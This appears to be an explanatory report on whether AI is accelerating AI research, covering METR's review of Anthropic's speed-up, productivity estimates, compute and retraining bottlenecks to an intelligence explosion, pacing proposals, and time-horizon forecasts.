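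The evaluators measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also showed the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Based on Anthropic's public models alone, Mythos could have been a one-time jump. The newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

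The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty in the benchmark, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

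Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that Anthropic's own speed-up is exaggerated.

METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

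### What caused the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. This finding bears most directly on the hundredfold argument, because it means capability growth can speed up even when training runs grow no faster than before. But Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly, so the finding is much weaker evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

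It also leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. This argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so it is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure but not a measurement that can replace it.

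An earlier acceleration shows how hard it is to identify a cause from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places it around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Over the same few months, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and inference compute. One of Epoch AI's four measures, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A new training method can evidently speed up progress on some tasks and not others, without AI having done any of the research.

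Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning on these points. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The details included estimates of algorithmic progress, which could have helped outsiders narrow down r.

The redactions also affect one of the more worrying findings. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that nothing in it contradicted this finding.

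Anthropic's public estimate had been slightly lower. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

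### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, and Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Researchers can speed up only the part of progress that comes from better software. Suppose software and training compute used to contribute equally, and the contribution from compute has not changed. For total progress to double, software has to improve three times as fast, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

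Software progress depends on researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of unusually fast progress, researchers have used up many of the easier improvements and need a larger speed-up to maintain the new pace. That brings Cotra's estimate of the speed-up to roughly 10, meaning each researcher gets about ten days of work done in a day, which is more than a company could achieve by giving each researcher nine assistants.

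The squaring makes this estimate very sensitive to METR's figure. The table follows Cotra's method without the final adjustment and assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of software progress | Speed of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 2.9× | 4.8× | 23× |

METR's alternative analyses thus allow anything from a small productivity gain to a 23-fold one. The answer also depends on how fast experiment compute grows. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, tripling software progress requires researchers to be 7.4 times as fast if experiment compute stays on its earlier trend, but only three times as fast if compute triples relative to that trend.

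In October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's tenfold figure. But they answered with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is plausible, but the polls add little support for it.

### Code, surveys and real research

Anthropic has published figures on AI's contribution to its work. It reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to a securities filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter.

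In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This percentage doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

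Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much researchers' total output rises when they produce eight times as much code (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of 8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are closer complements or closer substitutes, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis.

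Several things could make the true figure lower. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for the extra length would reduce Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart of all the dependencies between tasks in a project. And they may spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

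Kwa still concluded that coding tools alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.7. This speedup is well below what Cotra inferred for October, although Kwa's estimate was for the second quarter and excluded help with tasks other than coding.

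Applying the same square root to the 45-fold figure would give 6.7, much closer to Cotra's range. But Kwa's result was stable only because of a mathematical coincidence near an eightfold increase. At 45-fold, the result depends heavily on how well code can substitute for other research work, which nobody has measured.

Surveys are no more reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complains that Anthropic did not make clear what the number meant or how much the company believed it. People can misjudge even the direction of the effect. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, but the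 result is still a good reason not to take a reported 12-fold gain literally.

Well-specified tasks may not represent research. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals. If good judgment about what to try next is scarce, speeding up everything else will help less and less. But faster execution partly makes up for poor judgment. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

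This objection is weaker against METR's main estimate than against the figures for code. The Epoch index measures the models produced by the whole research process, including the choice of goals, so a bottleneck anywhere in that process would already have lowered the estimate. It is still uncertain whether models that improve twice as fast on benchmarks also improve twice as fast at open-ended work, including research.

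### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

A twofold speed-up can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose AI made research effort ten times larger and then stopped improving as a researcher. With λ at 0.7, software would at first improve five times as fast. But ideas would get harder to find, and research effort would again grow only as fast as companies could hire people, so the growth rate would gradually sink back to its old level.

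An explosion is much harder to produce while AI does only part of the work. If a tenfold gain in software only triples research effort, because people still have to do the rest, effort grows as S^0.48. The exponent in the growth formula becomes 0.7 × 0.48 − 0.5, or about −0.16, so the same λ and β that would produce an explosion under full automation produce a slowdown. But the share of the work that AI can do is rising quickly, so this result could change a lot within a year or two.

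METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and possibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up leads to the next, implies superintelligence within a year.

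These extrapolations are a poor basis for a precise date because they assume the recent trend will continue through the tasks AI has found hardest. But forecasters have recently underestimated progress. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A speedup much smaller than an intelligence explosion could undermine the plateau argument. Suppose that training compute has been growing fivefold a year and algorithms have been improving threefold, and that compute growth then falls to 1.4-fold, its rate if spending grows only as fast as the economy. Algorithms would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as before to keep effective compute growing at its old rate. That speedup is within the range of 2 to 3 that Cotra infers for Anthropic today. But Anthropic reached that pace while its compute was growing fast, and its researchers would have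 to maintain it with far less growth in compute for experiments.

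## How much do retraining and scarce experiment compute slow self-improvement?

Having to train each new model would probably only delay a software intelligence explosion, making it take between 1.2 and 3 times as long. A shortage of compute for experiments could stop it, but the main attempt to measure that risk reaches opposite conclusions depending on how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn from it.

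### Hundredfold runs on a fixed cluster

Patel's hundredfold requirement is hardest to get around when the stock of chips is fixed. Suppose a cluster has just trained a model in three months. A model that needs a hundred times more computation would take the same cluster 300 months, or 25 years, which is several times longer than the chips would last. If the original run used only a fifth of the company's chips, using all of them would still take five years. New chips would shorten the run, but a software intelligence explosion is by definition one that happens without them.

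In an explosion on fixed chips, each new model therefore has to come from a training run of similar or smaller size that uses its compute better, rather than from a run a hundred times larger. If researchers make training a hundred times more efficient, the cluster can achieve a hundredfold gain in effective compute in another three months, but with only a tenfold improvement the same gain takes two and a half years.

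Even then, the company has to wait for each training run to finish before the new model can do any research. Douglas and Patel discussed this delay in 2024.

### How much retraining slows things down

Tom Davidson estimated how much retraining slows self-improvement in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. On his median assumptions, once AI has fully automated AI research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though it could take as few as two doublings or more than ten. If AI researchers duplicate no work, the pace doubles after r/(r − 1) doublings of software, so five doublings correspond to an r of 1.25.

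Retraining adds a step to the cycle, so for the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. A developer can halve training time by using one doubling in training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. That doubling adds nothing to capability, so the pace doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of software, retraining means it takes two.

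This only works if a run that needs half the computation takes half the time. Davidson warns that if delays inside the computation prevent that, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

He also built simple spreadsheet models, in which retraining causes a longer delay. They start with a company that has just trained AGI with 1e29 FLOP. Its software efficiency at first doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. Half of the compute then goes to research and half to further training. In the version without retraining, all of the compute goes to research and better algorithms take effect at once. The table shows how long the modeled software takes to become infinitely efficient, though real software would reach some limit earlier.

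| r | Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | not reported | 10 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

An initial training run of 30 days roughly doubles the length of the explosion, and one of 100 days roughly triples it. The AI has already had a lot of training at the start, so new training takes a while to add much to the total. In Davidson's worked example, training becomes four times as efficient within 60 days, but the AI's accumulated effective compute grows only 1.6-fold.

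The spreadsheets and the 20% estimate differ because their assumptions differ about when training runs get shorter. In the theoretical calculation, developers shorten their runs gradually as software progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when progress is ten times faster than in 2025. In the spreadsheets, full automation arrives while a run still takes 100 or 30 days. Retraining therefore slows the explosion more when AI takes over AI research more suddenly.

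Developers would have a good reason to shorten their training runs in advance, because the best length for a run falls as methods improve faster. It would be about 44 days if software doubled every month and chips didn't improve. AI also seems to be speeding up research gradually, since METR estimates that Anthropic has already doubled its pace without full automation. The 30-day column is therefore probably a better guide than the 100-day one, although developers have so far been making their runs longer.

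One optimistic assumption in the spreadsheet is that developers keep adding training to the same AI and never start again. A new method sometimes requires a new network, and the developer then loses some or all of the earlier training. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil made a version in which each model has to start from scratch, but doesn't report its results.

However, the study leaves out improvements that don't need a new training run. A developer can give a model better instructions or tools, or store its parameters with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. If a company halves the cost of running its AI researchers, it can run twice as many of them the same day. Improvements in post-training can also arrive much faster than a new pretrained model. Davidson concluded that with three-month training runs, an explosion was unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless gains of this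 kind were large. Even a two-year explosion would be fast compared with any past period of AI progress, so retraining is a much stronger reason to doubt a sudden explosion than to doubt any explosion at all.

### What more experiments are worth

Researchers also need compute to find out which improvements work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Douglas guessed that ten times more compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster. That implies an elasticity of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. Patel called it 0.5, which would make the programme only 3.2 times faster.

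With an elasticity of 0.7, extra researchers would add little. If the exponents on compute and labour add up to 1, labour's exponent is 0.3, and a hundred times more research labour on the same chips would make progress only four times as fast. With the labour exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, progress would be 13 times as fast. Douglas was making a quick guess about one programme. The extra compute would have gone to larger training runs as well as more experiments, so the elasticity for experiments alone is probably lower than 0.7.

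These formulas also assume that the exponents stay the same however lopsided the mix of labour and compute becomes. That may be wrong if AI multiplies research labour by a hundred or a thousand while the number of chips stays fixed. The outcome then depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Taxis and drivers are complements, because a company with ten taxis gains very little from its hundredth driver.

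Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The standard formula for research effort F, with compute K and labour L, is

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 it becomes the simpler formula with fixed exponents. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with equal weights for the two.

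| Growth in research labour | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 30× | 10× | 2.0× |
| 10,000× | 2,550× | 100× | 2.0× |

With σ at 0.5, research effort can at most double, even with a billion AI researchers. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress has to slow. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could have produced one without AI.

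### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, run from 2014 to 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

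The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests they could replace one with the other. In the formula, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

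Whitfill and Wu first counted raw compute as the input to research and found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and found a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

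The results differ because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wages, but an experiment the size of the latest model became more expensive.

| Version of the estimate | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
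| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the alternative versions qualitatively similar to their main result. This is true of the estimates for near-frontier experiments, but the raw-compute estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The estimate for 2020 onward is also too imprecise to rule out complements.

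However, a σ just below 1 would still let research effort grow a lot. With equal weights and a σ of 0.89, it could grow more than 300-fold before reaching its ceiling, and a hundred times more labour would increase it about sevenfold. Lack of compute would eventually stall an explosion, but possibly after a great deal of progress.

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI thinks that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

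This assumption weakens both estimates. Because research compute is assumed to be always a third of training compute, the raw-compute estimate mostly reflects how quickly companies scaled up their training runs. They did this largely because larger models worked better, and the scale-up would look like substitution even if no experiment replaced a researcher. In the second estimate, the assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is the input whose effect Whitfill and Wu want to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

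So the study is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for settling it. Compute may not be much of an obstacle if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. But if they have to test ideas at close to full size, scarce compute could prevent an explosion even after AI has automated all the thinking.

### What a larger frontier does to experiments

A hundredfold increase in the size of the largest models would make the shortage of near-frontier experiments far worse. If a company uses a third as much compute for research as for its largest training run, and can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of that run, it could do about 333 experiments. If its next model is a hundred times larger and its research compute stays the same, it could do only about three experiments of the same relative size.

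Extra labour would not help much if experiments and labour were complements. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, running a hundredth as many experiments would cut research effort to 2% of its earlier level, even with a hundred times as many researchers. To avoid this, the company would have to increase its research compute a hundredfold too. Companies have expanded research and training together because their total compute has grown so fast, but on a fixed cluster, more compute for one would leave less for the other.

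An explosion made up of more efficient runs avoids this problem. If the largest run stays the same size, the company keeps its 333 experiments, and if it uses better algorithms to halve the run, it can do 666. Davidson's method for shortening a run would therefore also allow more experiments. But their number would grow much more slowly than AI labour, unless the company kept making its runs smaller and gave up most of the gain in capability.

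AI systems that do research also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate potential bottlenecks. On a fixed cluster, chips running AI researchers are unavailable for experiments. Making AI researchers more efficient would free some of those chips, but the gain is limited. If half of a company's research chips run AI researchers, moving nearly all of those chips to experiments would at most double the compute for experiments.

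### Learning from smaller experiments

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers rarely test an idea at full size. They try it on small models, measure how the benefit changes with scale, and extrapolate, much as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-4's performance.

Whitfill and Wu's model allows for learning from smaller experiments. A company that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size can run a thousand times as many. But the company gains only once if useful experiments stay at a thousandth of the frontier's size. Their condition for an explosion doesn't change, because the number of experiments is still fixed while labour keeps growing. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that they could learn from experiments a ten-thousandth the size of the frontier, then a hundred-thousandth, and so on.

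The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues offer some support for both sides. A researcher would have badly underestimated the Transformer from a single small run, but could have seen its advantage growing by comparing several. It was harder to know whether the advantage would keep growing at much larger scales.

Some improvements don't need a large test. It often takes engineers only minutes to test code that does the same calculation faster. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. But it would take about 70 such savings to double efficiency.

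AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. A human team with a limited budget already discards most of its ideas, but one with a thousand times more thinking time could predict results in more detail, design tests that answer several questions at once, and stop failing runs earlier. This is the best argument for treating labour and compute as substitutes, but it depends on judgment, which Anthropic says is still a relative weakness of its models. And if one in ten experiments currently leads to an improvement, perfect selection would make the same compute at most ten times as productive.

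Recent theoretical work has not settled how much retraining and scarce experiment compute would slow self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour in research, but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. A favourable result from such a model therefore does not rebut the bottleneck argument.

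Scarce experiment compute is more likely than retraining to prevent an intelligence explosion. A developer can shorten training runs as software improves, but has no equally reliable way to get more information from the same number of experiments. Still, scarce experiment compute seems unlikely to cap progress at its current pace, because researchers learn a lot from small models and from post-training existing ones.

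### Anthropic's delayed training run

A recent decision by Anthropic gave forecasters a chance to estimate how much the next large run matters. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. The delay applies only to pretraining (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026), so other research and development can continue.

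The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or half a day or less for each week that Anthropic waits. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

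The figure is so small mainly because research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's existing models can keep writing code and running experiments, and the company can use the chips for other work. When pretraining begins, it will benefit from whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks later is about 13% more efficient, and if they improve tenfold a year, it is about 30% more efficient. The resulting model is better, which makes up for some of the lost time.

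Post-training can also continue on older models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build even smarter systems without better pretraining. Their paper, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examines a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

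They admit they don't know how far post-training can go without better pretraining. Pachocki's data show that pretraining loss has fallen remarkably fast over the past year or so. If pretraining is still contributing that much, the next large run may matter more than the two-to-three-day estimate implies.

The same group has estimated the effects of other ways to slow AI. Amodei proposed a 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company uses a significantly more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed limiting the share of compute that companies can use to make AI more capable.

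| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait before each new model does AI research | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
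| Capability research limited to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

The measures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's delay happens once and the others would apply throughout the period. But the difference between a few days and a year fits the view that AI progress depends more on the compute available for research every day than on when any single run starts. The estimates are not independent evidence for that view, because they come from one group's modelling, and a model in which AI research stays productive without a new pretraining run will naturally show little harm from delaying the run.

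Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company can lose much of its lead over its rivals even if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later.

A short delay is also a much milder test than a permanent limit on the size of training runs, because Anthropic's researchers can save the better methods they develop over six weeks and use them in January, on a cluster that is probably larger than in November.

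## If compute growth slows before AGI, how long would progress stall?

Progress would probably continue at between an eighth and a half of its recent pace. The best models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a week, and at the recent rate they would reach tasks that take a year in about two years. If spending on compute grew only as fast as the economy does today, that would take roughly four to sixteen years. The estimate depends mainly on whether algorithms keep improving when compute hardly grows, and on how much of the recent progress came from one-time gains.

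### A halt, a slowdown or a pause

A plateau could mean that capability stops rising altogether, rises at a slower steady rate, or stays level for years and then jumps when somebody finds a new method.

A complete halt is unlikely, because chips, algorithms and data would all have to stop improving at about the same time. Suppose a developer's research effort stops growing when algorithms are improving threefold a year, and β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. In the standard model of research, progress then keeps slowing but never stops, and after t years algorithms are better by a factor of (1 + 0.55t)². That is 2.4 times after one year, 14 times after five and 42 times after ten. A hundredfold gain would take about 16 years, compared with a little over four at the original rate.

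Progress slows if compute keeps growing at a lower rate, whereas a pause is a stall that more compute would not end. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper on progress towards artificial superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat larger scale and a change of method as separate routes, so one could be blocked while the other stays open. They think AI might meet no major obstacle before the end of the decade, in which case effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold. They consider it just as possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by then.

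Nobody can calculate how long a pause would last. If researchers had a 10% chance each year of finding the missing idea, the median wait would be about six and a half years. With a 30% chance each year, it would be about two years.

### How slower compute growth feeds through

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR measures each task's length by how long human experts take to do it, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that length. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the AI spends on them, which is usually much less.

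Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute and A the efficiency of algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. They then apply the usual formula for research, with experiment compute E as the only input:

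growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

When E grows steadily, A settles at a growth rate λ/β times as high. This takes only months while compute is growing as fast as it has been. If compute for training and experiments both grow at a rate g, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Halving compute growth (g) therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Slower compute growth limits both the size of training runs and the number of experiments that could improve algorithms.

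The formula works only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ stayed constant from 2019 to 2025 because time horizons and compute both grew exponentially. They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. As a rough check, fourfold annual growth in compute would, with those values, double the time horizon every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR originally measured.

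A γ of 0.454 also means that a hundredfold increase in training compute, with no change in algorithms, makes the horizon about eight times longer, which is three doublings. If the same increase only halved a model's errors per step, the horizon would double once.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models trained by the same methods with different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of time horizon against compute, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

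The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. Using that figure instead of actual compute raised the R² to 0.949.

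This is fairly good evidence that time horizons follow a power law in compute, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive. It also tests only half of the theory, because a constant γ doesn't show whether algorithms improve in proportion to experiment compute. That assumption is what makes the predicted slowdown so severe.

The slope may also be too steep for long tasks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 came out in 2024, when even the best models had horizons of roughly half an hour or less.

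### Why the hardest milestones slip most

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending. Under that projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 stays at the 2029–2030 rate and that chips keep getting cheaper as before.

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
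| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years late |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years late |

The delays differ because an easy milestone arrives before the slowdown or soon after it, while a harder one needs more growth at the slower rate. Suppose compute growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due at the start of 2029 would arrive in 2031, two years late, because the remaining year of growth would take three years. One that was due at the start of 2031 would arrive in 2037, six years late.

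Requiring higher reliability delays a milestone, just as requiring a longer task does. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, recent models have 80% horizons four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons, a gap of two or three doublings. At the trend rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach a given task length at 80% reliability one to two years after reaching it at 50%.

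When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, to allow for diminishing returns, the formula fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (an R² of 0.972), and the forecast delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They therefore regard their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns are diminishing.

A much larger assumption has the opposite effect. The model treats experiment compute as the only input to research, so extra researchers make no difference, whether they are people or AI systems. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. It uses estimates for OpenAI, in which labour has about twice the weight of compute and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.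 But it still assumes a human workforce, and AI could add labour much faster than a company can hire.

### Time horizons in 2026

The table gives METR's measurements for recent models, as Metavert copied them from METR's data file. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
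| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
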